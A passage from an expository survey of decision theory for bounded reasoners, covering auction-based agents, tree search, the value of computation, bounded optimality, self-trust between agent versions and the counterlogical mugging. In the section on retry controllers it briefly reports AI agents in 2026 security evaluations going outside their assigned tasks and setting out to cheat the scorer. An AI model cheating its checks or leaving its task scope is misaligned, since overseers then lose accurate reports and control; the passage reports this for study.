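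A deterministic BRIA takes $a_1$ here. Whenever it does so, even as a test, $p$ is 1 for that round and the agent receives 3/4, so Theorem 3 applies. In simple problems like this, BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome one should expect on learning that one has taken it. They do this without calculating any conditional probabilities. But the guarantee requires a predictor that anticipates the tests. The predictor in the previous section didn't, because it had access only to the agent's beliefs. With such a predictor, $a_1$ may yield a low reward whenever the agent tests it, and the BRIA can learn to avoid it.

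Another response to the trouble with regret is to change what the learner has to compete with. In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a hypothesis gives each option a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary can pick any distribution from the set in each round. The learner only has to match the best payoff it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis:

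$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x, y)]$$

where $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, $x$ an option and $y$ the outcome. Applied to the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis could state that the sure option pays 1/2 and the contrary one anything from 0 to 1. The value of $V^*$ is then 1/2, and an agent that always takes the sure option matches it.

Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time and falls short of $V^*$ by a total of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. A BRIA has no such guaranteed rate. Their result covers only hypotheses consisting of linear constraints on the average outcome, with a further geometric condition. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so probably no polynomial-time learner exists for them. The result also requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be true, whereas a BRIA's guarantees don't.

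### Slow learning and short sight

The BRIA guarantees don't apply to any particular round, and the auction can be extremely slow. Suppose the hypothesis in first place keeps winning with bids of 0.4, and a better one is number 100 on the list. The better one must save more than 0.4 from an allowance of $1/(10{,}000\,n)$ before it can win, which takes about $10^{1737}$ rounds. A larger allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ also meets the conditions and cuts the wait to about four million rounds. But it also loosens the limit on the agent's average overestimation, which over those four million rounds is about 0.0016 a round, more than 200 times the limit under the smaller allowance.

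Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that in decision problems of this kind, a logical question can affect the reward only if something settles it by a fixed time. A question about a digit of $\pi$ meets this condition, but a bet that pays 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true has no obvious payment date, because checking even numbers one by one could refute the conjecture but never confirm it.

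They propose a market that turns such bets into a game. An opponent of the conjecture names a finite list of even numbers, and whoever holds the bet wins if every number on the list is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the holder always wins, and the bet's price goes to 1 in the limit, even if no proof exists. For more complicated sentences, they prove this only when one side has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent. The market prices sentences, and they don't use it to build an agent that chooses.

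The most serious restriction is that a BRIA tries to maximize only the current round's reward. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 but leaves only an option worth 0.1 the next day, after which the original choice returns. Option B gives 0.5 and has no after-effects. A hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.6 is always right, so the BRIA eventually takes A almost every time it has the choice. It then averages 0.35 a day, although it could have averaged 0.5 by taking B. A BRIA can also make irreversible mistakes, because the criterion requires it to keep testing a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate, even if the hypothesis keeps recommending an option that ruins all later rounds.

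### Auctions for plans with several steps

The BRIA criterion does not seem to have a proved extension to long-term plans. A forum comment, *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which reports joint thinking with Sam Eisenstat, describes problems with the obvious attempts. If hypotheses bid separately for each action, a rival can ruin a plan by slightly outbidding it at one essential step. Selling a whole sequence of actions for a single payment prevents this, but then the rules must specify whether the buyer has to resell when someone offers more. If the buyer can refuse, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy very long sequences and use the steady income to keep everyone else out.

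Forced resale creates what the comment calls the Hyena problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip the next day, and the day after that to a reward of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The right to the reward is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should pay up to 10 for it. But a "hyena" can wait for the flip, then force a purchase at 11 after heads and bid nothing after tails. The sensible bidder now gets 11 or 5, an average of 8, so it will bid no more than 8 and lose the auction to someone bidding on a worse action worth 9.

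Bidding lower doesn't help if the hyena only has to beat the original bid. After a bid of $b$, the sensible bidder receives just over $b$ for heads and 5 for tails, which is less than $b$ on average unless $b$ is close to 5 or lower. Competition between several hyenas might raise the resale price towards 15 and solve the problem, but the rules don't ensure this.

The comment suggests letting the sensible bidder make its bids conditional on the coin, but the bidder would then have to track details that don't affect the expected value. Another suggestion is to use a separate prediction market to supply accurate beliefs, but tying that market too closely to the auction could bring back the original problem with actions that the agent never tries.

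*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, which passes money back along the chain of actions. Each bidder is a copy of a language model with its own instructions and a fixed bid. The winner at each step pays its bid to the winner of the step before and keeps any reward from its own action. If the first winner bids 3, the second bids 5 and the second action earns a reward of 8, the first winner gains 2 and the second gains 3. An early action can therefore be profitable even if the reward comes only at the end. The system descends from older market-based learners, such as Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, not from BRIAs.

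Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid in a situation ends up close to the value of the best available bidder:

$$V^*(x) - \varepsilon_{\max} \le \beta_\infty(x) \le V^*(x)$$

Here $\beta_\infty(x)$ is the highest bid from any bidder that keeps winning in situation $x$ and never goes bankrupt. $V^*(x)$ is the most that any eligible bidder can expect to receive there from rewards and the next winner's payment, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the most by which a newcomer's bid may exceed the current top bid. A bidder goes bankrupt if it pays too much, and newcomers outbid it if it pays too little.

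The proof requires that the same situation recur forever, that its payoffs stay fixed, and that good newcomers keep arriving. A BRIA needs none of these conditions. A further theorem shows that the market's average regret goes to zero, but it assumes that the market's bids approach the true long-run values of the actions, which is the hard part of learning to plan.

The experimental results are mixed. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of restricted bidders built on one small model rose from 15.9% to 57.0% correct in its best run, but the average over runs was only 43.9%. A single unrestricted copy of that model scored 51.9%. On a financial research task, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% for a version without auctions and 45.0% for a single unrestricted agent.

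## Planning by search and deciding how long to compute

An agent that knows the rules of its environment can plan by working out where each sequence of actions leads, without trying any of them. In chess, where both players know the rules and see the whole board, any uncertainty about who wins with best play is logical. A player also has to decide when to stop calculating and move.

### Search as evidence about a fixed value

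Score a game 1 if White wins, 1/2 if it is drawn and 0 if Black wins. The value of a position $s$ is the result if both sides play as well as possible:

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions that one legal move can reach. The rules end every game eventually, so every position has a definite value. Finding it is another matter. As Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out, a short description determines the value of every endgame with few pieces, but generating the table of those values takes extensive computation. For the full game, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), remark that a program could pick the right move and still take $10^{50}$ times too long.

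Practical programs look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Suppose White can play A or B, and the program's evaluation function rates the resulting positions at 0.6 and 0.5. The program then rates the positions after Black's three replies to A at 0.7, 0.65 and 0.3. Black would choose the last reply, so the estimate for A falls to 0.3 and White now prefers B. The three ratings are evidence about the value of A, much as the red light was evidence about the valve, except that they follow from things the player already knew.

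The ratings can be wrong, and a program that takes the lowest one treats it as exact. Suppose each reply really leads to a draw, worth 0.5, and each rating is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. The lowest rating is then 0.4 unless all three are too high, so on average it is $\tfrac78 \times 0.4 + \tfrac18 \times 0.6 = 0.425$, which is below the true value of 0.5. The bias gets worse with more replies. A program that treated the ratings as evidence would correct for it.

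Monte Carlo tree search estimates values by playing games out to the end. Its best-known form is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. UCT starts at the current position and moves down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it picks the move $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average result of move $i$ so far for the player making it, $n_i$ is the number of times UCT has tried the move, and $n$ is the total number of tries from that position. The second term favours moves with few tries. On reaching a new position, UCT adds it to the tree, plays random moves to the end of the game, and records the result at every position it passed through.

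The randomness in the results comes from the program, not from the game. Suppose a move by White allows 20 replies, one of which wins for Black while the other 19 lose. The move is worth 0 to White, because Black can choose the winning reply. If the program picks Black's replies at random, White wins about 95% of the simulated games. After 1,000 games the standard error is about 0.007, so the usual confidence interval would be narrow and close to 0.95. More games would shrink the standard error without moving the estimate toward 0.

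UCT avoids this in the long run because it comes to favour the reply that works for Black, but this shift means that its samples no longer have a fixed average. If the first 100 games average 0.95 and Black wins the next 100, the running average is still 0.475. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, note that statistical rules for a fixed average don't strictly apply to such samples, although the rules worked well in their tests. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, makes the related point that mathematical statements are distinct and distinguishable even when they look alike, so their truth values aren't independent draws from a common source.

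### The value of a computation

In the 1960s James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations as one would choose experiments, by how much they should improve the decision. Let $b$ be the agent's current beliefs and $\mu_a(b)$ the expected utility of action $a$ under them. An agent that stops now gets $\max_a \mu_a(b)$. The value of a computation $c$ is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}[V(b')] - \mathrm{cost}(c) - \max_a \mu_a(b)$$

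where $b'$ stands for the beliefs after the computation, and $V(b')$ for what the agent can then expect if it continues or stops in the best way, less any further costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives this definition in words and traces it to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. The agent should compute as long as some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act.

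In the bet on a digit of $\pi$, the agent takes the sure 0.6 if it does no computing. If it computes the digit first, it gets either 1 or 0.6 with equal probability, for an average of 0.8. Computing the digit is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2. The $10^{100}$-th digit costs far more than that, but the millionth might not. The theory can thus account for Savage's cost of thinking.

A computation has no value if it can't change the agent's choice. Suppose a quick partial calculation would move the agent's probability for a 1 from 0.5 to either 0.55 or 0.45. The agent would take the sure payment of 0.6 either way, so the calculation gains nothing. If it could move the probability to 0.7 or 0.3, the agent would average $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.65$, a gain of 0.05.

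Now suppose the agent wins the prize of 1 only if two digits are both 1. If it treats the digits as independent, the bet is worth 0.25 and it takes the sure 0.6. Computing one digit would either lower the bet's value to 0 or raise it to 0.5, which is still less than 0.6. Since one digit alone never changes the choice, an agent that considers only the gain from the next computation stops at once.

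A two-step plan does better. The agent computes one digit, gives up if it is 0, and otherwise computes the other. With probability 1/4 both are 1 and it gains 0.4 over the sure payment, which is 0.1 on average. It always computes one digit and half the time computes two, so with a cost of $c$ per digit the plan gains

$$0.1 - 1.5c$$

This is positive if $c$ is below about 0.067. At a cost of 0.02 the plan gains 0.07, while the short-sighted agent gains nothing.

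### When looking one step ahead is enough

Hay and colleagues prove that the short-sighted rule can stop too early, but it never computes when the best policy would stop. Stopping is certainly right only if the rule would also stop in every situation that further computing could lead to. The two-digit bet fails this condition, because once one digit is known to be 1, knowing the other is worth 0.2 and the rule would continue.

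Some problems meet the condition. Sunehag describes a controller program that asks a language model for a candidate answer, checks it, and decides whether to return it or try again. As an illustration, suppose there is an even chance that the model can solve a task at all, that if it can, each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and that an attempt costs 0.05 against a prize of 1. After $k$ failures the probability that the task is within reach is

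$$\frac{0.7^k}{1 + 0.7^k}$$

so another attempt is worth 0.3 times this figure, less 0.05. That is 0.1 at the start and slightly above zero after four failures, and it turns negative after five. Further failures only lower it, so the short-sighted rule is exactly right and the controller should give up after five.

This assumes that the check accepts only real solutions. Sunehag cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that went outside their assigned tasks during security evaluations in 2026. In most cases where agents set out to cheat the scorer, the task had no solution because of an oversight. An agent rewarded for passing the check can still have reason to continue when no amount of computing would solve the task.

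The best policy also has a limit on how much it computes on average. If $N$ is the number of computations and each costs $c$, then Hay and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i\Big)$$

where $U_i$ is the actual utility of option $i$. The bracket is what the agent would gain from knowing everything for free. In the two-digit bet that is 0.1, so at a cost of 0.02 the agent should never plan to compute more than five digits on average, and the plan above uses 1.5.

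There may be no limit on how much an agent should compute on a single occasion. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation reduces its payoff by 0.008 of the prize. The best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. When they are equal, the next two simulations give one success and one failure with probability $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$, whichever frequency is the true one, and the numbers are equal again. The chance of still being undecided after 20 simulations is about 0.0003. In a very unlucky case the total deduction could exceed the prize, and the agent would still be right to continue each time, because past deductions don't affect the value of the next simulation.

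### Why a simulation is not a trial

UCT takes its formula from the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner receives the reward of every option it tries. According to Hay and colleagues, this is the wrong model for search. Simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a bandit rule simulates moves that currently seem bad too rarely. Bandit rules also have no stopping condition, because bandit problems go on forever.

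Another difference is that one can't rank computations separately. For bandits with independent options and discounted rewards, John Gittins proved that one can score each option based on that option alone and always try the one with the highest score. This can fail for computations, because the best one can depend on an option that none of them examines. Suppose one option is equally likely to be worth $-1.5$ or $1.5$, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known worth. Finding out the exact worth of either uncertain option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should examine the riskier option first, which gives an expected payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the safer one. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should start with the safer one, which gives 1.20 rather than 1.14.

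Hay and colleagues suggest a compromise, the "blinkered" policy, which considers doing any number of computations as long as they are all about the same option. It would solve the two-digit bet, because both digits bear on the same option. In tests with 25 options whose success rates were unknown, it clearly beat the short-sighted rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. It also beat a bandit rule to which the researchers had added a good stopping rule.

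They then tested the idea in Go by modifying Pachi, a strong program, to choose simulations at the current position by an upper bound on their value and to use UCT deeper in the tree. The modified program moved as soon as every further simulation seemed to be worth less than a small threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 by 9 board, with 10,000 simulations a move, it won up to 64% of games against ordinary UCT. Each experiment had 1,000 games, so the improvement is too large to be chance. But the two programs also had different stopping rules, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better simulations.

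### Reasoning about reasoning

Working out the value of a computation takes computation. Calculating $0.1 - 1.5c$ took arithmetic, and the agent could have asked whether that arithmetic was worth doing, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on without end.

Good proposed that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after allowing for the resources it uses to deliberate, and called this type II rationality. Researchers now call reasoning about which computations to do metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* describes it as a decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the agent receives a negative reward for each computation until it stops and acts. As Russell and Subramanian point out, this problem is often harder than the original one. For example, a chess player who tried to work out the best order in which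 to examine moves would run out of time.

One way to end the regress is to do the metareasoning with a rule that takes little compute, and to follow it without asking whether it is optimal. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), derive a formula for the value of one more search step, assuming that this step will be the last. They show that the assumption is untenable in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. This result gives some reason to trust the rule in Othello, but doesn't guarantee that it will work in other games.

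Such rules suit games particularly well. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarizes Russell and Wefald as assuming that the agent knows the outcome of each action but not how good that outcome is. A chess player, for example, knows exactly which position a move produces. In the pump example, the operator was unsure about the outcome itself, and thinking could not have revealed the state of the valve.

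### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian end the regress by changing what one optimizes. They don't look for the best action, or the best series of computations before an action, but for the best program that a given machine can run. If $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that run on it, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each, a bounded-optimal agent runs

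$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when the program runs in real time. Any time the program spends on metareasoning already counts against it in $V$. A machine with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. One or more of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, clock included.

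They work out the best program in a simple case. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a deadline is due in 8 seconds, the agent should run only the 7-second procedure. Now suppose that the deadline can come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, with equal probability, and that the agent then takes the best action it has found. The 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it earns $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one earns

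$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

since with probability 0.5 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and with probability 0.3 it comes later.

If the agent doesn't know how likely different deadlines are, it can run a program suited to a deadline of 1 second, then programs suited to 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. By the time it finishes the first program suited to a deadline of at least $T$ seconds, it has used less than $4T$ seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it would therefore always have an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded optimal if it needs only some constant factor of extra speed to match every other program in sufficiently complex environments. This requirement is weaker than bounded optimality, but a designer can often meet it without knowing the exact machine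 or deadline.

Bounded optimality doesn't tell the designer how to find the best program. For a single bet on a digit of $\pi$, the best program is either "take A" or "take B", with no computation, and a designer who hasn't computed the digit can't tell which. MacFie explains that, in general, the best output for a problem with one input is simply the true answer. We therefore have to judge a method over a whole set of inputs. If the bets cover many remote digits, a program can't store all the answers, so comparing methods becomes informative.

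Oesterheld and colleagues object that Russell's approach moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may then face the same paradoxes of self-reference. They add that bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design, whereas a BRIA can be constructed using an auction. However, a BRIA is only sure to behave well in the long run, while a bounded-optimal program is the best one from the start.

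### AIXItl and games with costly computation

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that also searches over programs. It considers policies given by programs of at most $l$ bits, each limited to $t$ computation steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of expected reward. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate their expected reward. It then chooses each action by running all the remaining programs and following the one with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well, by AIXI's measure of expected reward, as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates.

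AIXItl takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per action, plus a single search for proofs that takes time exponential in their length. Even for programs of 1,000 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. The limit $t$ applies only to the programs AIXItl chooses among, and AIXItl itself far exceeds it. The BRIA auction also follows the candidate with the highest believable promise, but it judges promises by the rewards that follow and not by proofs, so it needs far less computation. AIXItl's advantage is that it plans for later rewards, which a BRIA ignores.

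Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extend game theory to account for the computation players do. In their model, each player chooses a Turing machine, and the player's utility depends on the outcome and the complexity of the machine's computation. In one example, a single player sees a large number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer adds 10 to the player's utility, a wrong answer subtracts 10, and declining to answer adds 1. Standard theory recommends always giving the correct answer. When computation lowers utility, a player who is sure to find the answer by testing the number should test it only if doing so lowers utility by less than 9. Otherwise, the player should decline unless they can guess well enough without the test.

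Penalties for computation can also remove an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In the usual equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random with equal chances. Suppose running a machine that randomizes subtracts slightly more from a player's payoff than running one that always plays the same move. Against a random opponent every move does equally well, so each player would do better to avoid the extra penalty by always playing one move, such as rock. But an opponent who knows this would play paper, and the first player would then want to switch, so no pair of machines is an equilibrium. As with bounded optimality, the model specifies which machines would be best responses but not how a player with limited time would find them.

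### Probabilities that change by thinking

The formula for the value of a computation can give a purely logical computation a positive value only if the agent's probabilities break the ordinary rules of probability, yet it averages over possible results as though those probabilities were sound. An agent that obeyed the rules would already give each candidate for a digit of $\pi$ probability 0 or 1. Computing the digit could never change its choice, so the value of every purely logical computation would be minus the penalty for the resources it uses.

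MacFie doubts that the usual constraints carry over, because the arguments for them assume uncertainty about physical facts. A theory of bounded reasoning, MacFie suggests, may need additional or different constraints. The results of Hay and colleagues are easiest to justify when the computations are simulations that use real random numbers, because their outcomes then have ordinary probabilities. Applying the same results to the next branch of a chess tree is harder to justify.

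The formula requires the agent's current estimate for each action to equal the average of the estimates it expects to have after computing, which is a weaker requirement than logical omniscience. Suppose a chess program rates a certain kind of attack at 0.6 and, on average, deeper search lowers the rating to 0.5. The program then misjudges both the attack and the value of searching further. It can correct this by checking its records of earlier searches and initially rating such attacks at 0.5. Logical inductors meet the requirement only in the limit, and their algorithm takes far too much computation to use for deciding whether to think for another minute.

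## Keeping to a plan while reasoning continues

An agent usually keeps reasoning after it starts to act, so it makes the later choices in a plan after working out more of what its beliefs imply. In most cases the agent should welcome this when it makes the plan. But in some problems, the further reasoning leads it to abandon a plan that was worth keeping.

### Leaving a choice to a later self

Suppose an engineer must decide tomorrow whether to build a footbridge from a particular design. Equations she already has determine whether the design will hold, but her computer needs all night to solve them. For now, she assigns a probability of 0.7 that it will hold. Building is worth 10 if the design holds and $-20$ if it doesn't, and not building is worth 0. If she fixes the choice tonight, building is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ on average. If she waits for the result, she will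 build only if the design holds, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average.

The case for waiting assumes that her beliefs will be better tomorrow than tonight. If the program has a bug that makes its answer right only half the time, and she will trust it tomorrow anyway, waiting is worth $0.5 \times 7 - 0.5 \times 6 = 0.5$, and she should choose tonight. Whoever decides tomorrow must also share her goals. If the choice passes to a contractor who earns a fee for every bridge and will build whatever the result, waiting is worth only 1.

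When both conditions hold, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}(U \mid a)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}(U \mid a)$$

provided, as with the value of a computation, that the agent's current estimates equal the average of those it expects to have later. The later self can always take the action that looks best now, and will choose another only if it looks better by then. For logical inductors, the self-trust theorem gives a further reason to rely on later probabilities.

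The rule also assumes that nothing in the world responds to how the later self would choose. This holds for the engineer's bridge, but it might fail when the plan involves predictors or other players.

### Trust between versions of one agent

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that could change its later self would leave it alone. They say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The practical concern is whether an AI system's safeguards would survive if the system could rewrite itself.

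Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's earlier work on tiling, from 2013, concerned agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent would like to reason that whatever its later self proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this about its own proof system, except for sentences it can already prove. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this.

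In this model, the agent's memory is part of the observation to which its policy $\pi$ responds. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to give certain actions for certain other observations. Each has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. Replacing every self-modification with its double and writing the forced actions directly into the policy gives the effective policy $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$.

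The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, and so always judge by their prior beliefs $p$. The version called UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

A problem is fair if any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair problem, a self-modifying policy $\pi$ has the same expected utility as $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could give lower utility to agents that don't modify themselves.

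Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every choice in advance, so there is no later self for the agent to trust. They want results that respect the Vingean Principle, according to which an agent should be able to trust a later self without predicting exactly what it will do. The engineer does this when she trusts tomorrow's self without knowing whether she will build.

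Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is more promising because it chooses an action for each observation separately:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

But its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets 10 for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $q$ to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is $5q$ and that of green is $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above 2/3. An agent that expected such failures would have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

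We can rule out these failures by assuming that every policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good action by action. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its later decision instead. It has five assumptions:

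- A self-modification changes the response to only one observation, which can't be the current one, and can't force another self-modification.
- Forcing an action is worth the same as performing the harmless double when the policy would have given that action anyway.
- The agent expects "whatever action is best later" to do at least as well as the best particular action it could name.
- The later action that looks best by itself also looks best in combination with the best action now.
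- The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which action the rule will pick.

Let $a_m$ be an action now that forces $\bar a$ later, and let $\hat a_m$ be its harmless double. With $a$ ranging over actions that don't modify the agent, the argument is

$$E(u \mid a_m) = E(u \mid \hat a_m,\ \bar a \text{ later}) \;\le\; \max_a E(u \mid a,\ \text{best action later}) \;=\; \max_a E(u \mid a)$$

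The second assumption gives the first equality, and the third assumption gives the inequality. The last step holds because the agent knows its later self will take the action that looks best. So forcing a choice is never worth more than the best action that leaves the choice open.

Demski and colleagues present their proofs as sketches and point out several weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe. The third assumption requires the agent to know how good its later action will be, or to overestimate it, without knowing what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations, and the available method for doing this without contradiction isn't computationally feasible.

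These theorems have another gap, which matters more for a bounded agent. The later self may have made more observations, but it hasn't reasoned any further, because both selves can evaluate every expectation under $p$. The theorems therefore don't yet cover the engineer, whose later self differs from her present one only in having solved the equations.

### Learning about programs by running them

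Vanessa Kosoy's Turing reinforcement learning includes an agent whose reasoning advances. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. Kosoy adds a computer to the usual model, so that at each step the agent can act on the world or run a program for a limited time and see the output. It learns regularities among programs much as it learns regularities in its surroundings. It can also form hypotheses that connect the two, for example that some physical process behaves like a certain program.

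Suppose a lock gate opens each day at a time that a short but slow program $P_1$ calculates. The agent can learn this from a few days of watching because $P_1$ is short. But if running $P_1$ takes two days, the answer always comes too late. A fast but very long program $P_2$ gives the same outputs. Learning directly that the gate follows $P_2$ would take far more days of watching, because many other long programs would fit the same few observations. However, the agent can use its free time to run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then use $P_2$ to predict when the gate will open, although it has watched the gate for only a few days.

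Kosoy wants, but has not proved, a guarantee that the number of observations of the world the agent needs grows only in proportion to the complexity of the physical rule, and the number of test runs only in proportion to the complexity of the mathematical rule.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's description of this research programme, renames such agents "metacognitive". The old name suggested that the environment contained no traps, meaning irreversible mistakes. With traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a Bayesian agent, no matter how few hypotheses it has. But running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by running programs. It can then use those facts to plan more safely in the world and to improve how it learns.

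Kosoy sees several advantages in metacognitive agents over logical induction. A metacognitive agent chooses which programs to run, while a logical inductor learns from theorems in an order it doesn't control, which Kosoy considers bound to be extremely inefficient. Kosoy also wants guarantees, with useful rates, about how well the agent achieves its goals and not just about its beliefs. The agenda has no finished algorithm yet, only starting points. One is a set of known methods for learning a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states). The learner can run the automaton on inputs it chooses, and it receives a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong description. The number of runs and proposals it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton.

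For the agent at the lock gate, running a program takes time but does no other harm. A bounded agent can also face problems in which it does worse because its later self will know the program's output.

### The counterlogical mugging

A reliable predictor picks a remote digit of $\pi$ without knowing whether it is odd or even, then tells the agent its terms. If the digit is odd, the predictor will ask the agent for 100. If the digit is even, the predictor will pay the agent 10,000, but only if it concludes that the agent would have paid the 100 had the digit been odd. Both then learn the digit.

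An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each parity probability one half, so a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

while refusing is worth nothing. Suppose the digit turns out to be odd. Paying is now worth $-100$, and an agent that goes by its current beliefs refuses. The predictor foresees this, so an agent of this kind gets nothing when the digit is even either. Avoiding the computation doesn't help, because a request for money already reveals that the digit is odd.

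The later self has the same goals as the earlier one and better beliefs, so both conditions for trust hold. The problem arises because the payment the agent receives for an even digit depends on what it would do if the digit were odd. An updateless agent pays when the digit is odd, because it follows the policy that looked best before it knew the digit.

The problem is a variant of counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009 using a coin flip instead of a digit of $\pi$. Unlike the coin flip, the digit could not have turned out differently, so an agent that pays when the digit is odd does so for the sake of a logically impossible case. The agent also has to trust that the predictor didn't choose the digit already knowing it was odd.

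The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* has the same structure. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and it knows a bit $b$ that the predictor doesn't know. When $b = 1$, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken 5 had $b$ been 0. The case $b = 0$ corresponds to the odd digit, and taking 5 instead of 10 corresponds to paying. If the reward is 100, an agent that takes 5 when $b = 0$ and 10 when $b = 1$ averages $(5 + 110)/2 = 57.5$, while one that always takes 10 averages 10.

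An agent that learns from a logical inductor ends up always taking 10. When $b = 0$, no reward depends on the prediction, so 10 is better than 5. When $b = 1$, today's action can't change what the agent would have done if $b$ had been 0, so 10 is still better. Exploration confirms both conclusions. This predictor is much more powerful than the agent and can even foresee when it will explore. The result therefore can't be blamed on the predictor's limits, as it could in the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor knew no more than the agent's own market.

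Garrabrant argues that the situation is common, although the example is contrived. People who keep secrets often act as they would if they had no secret, even when this leaves them worse off, and poker players often play strong and weak hands alike. An agent that doesn't yet know $b$, but can tell that it will take 10 either way, might also want to commit to taking 5. It would then prefer a different decision theory to its own, so its theory doesn't tile.

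### Choosing a policy with an early market

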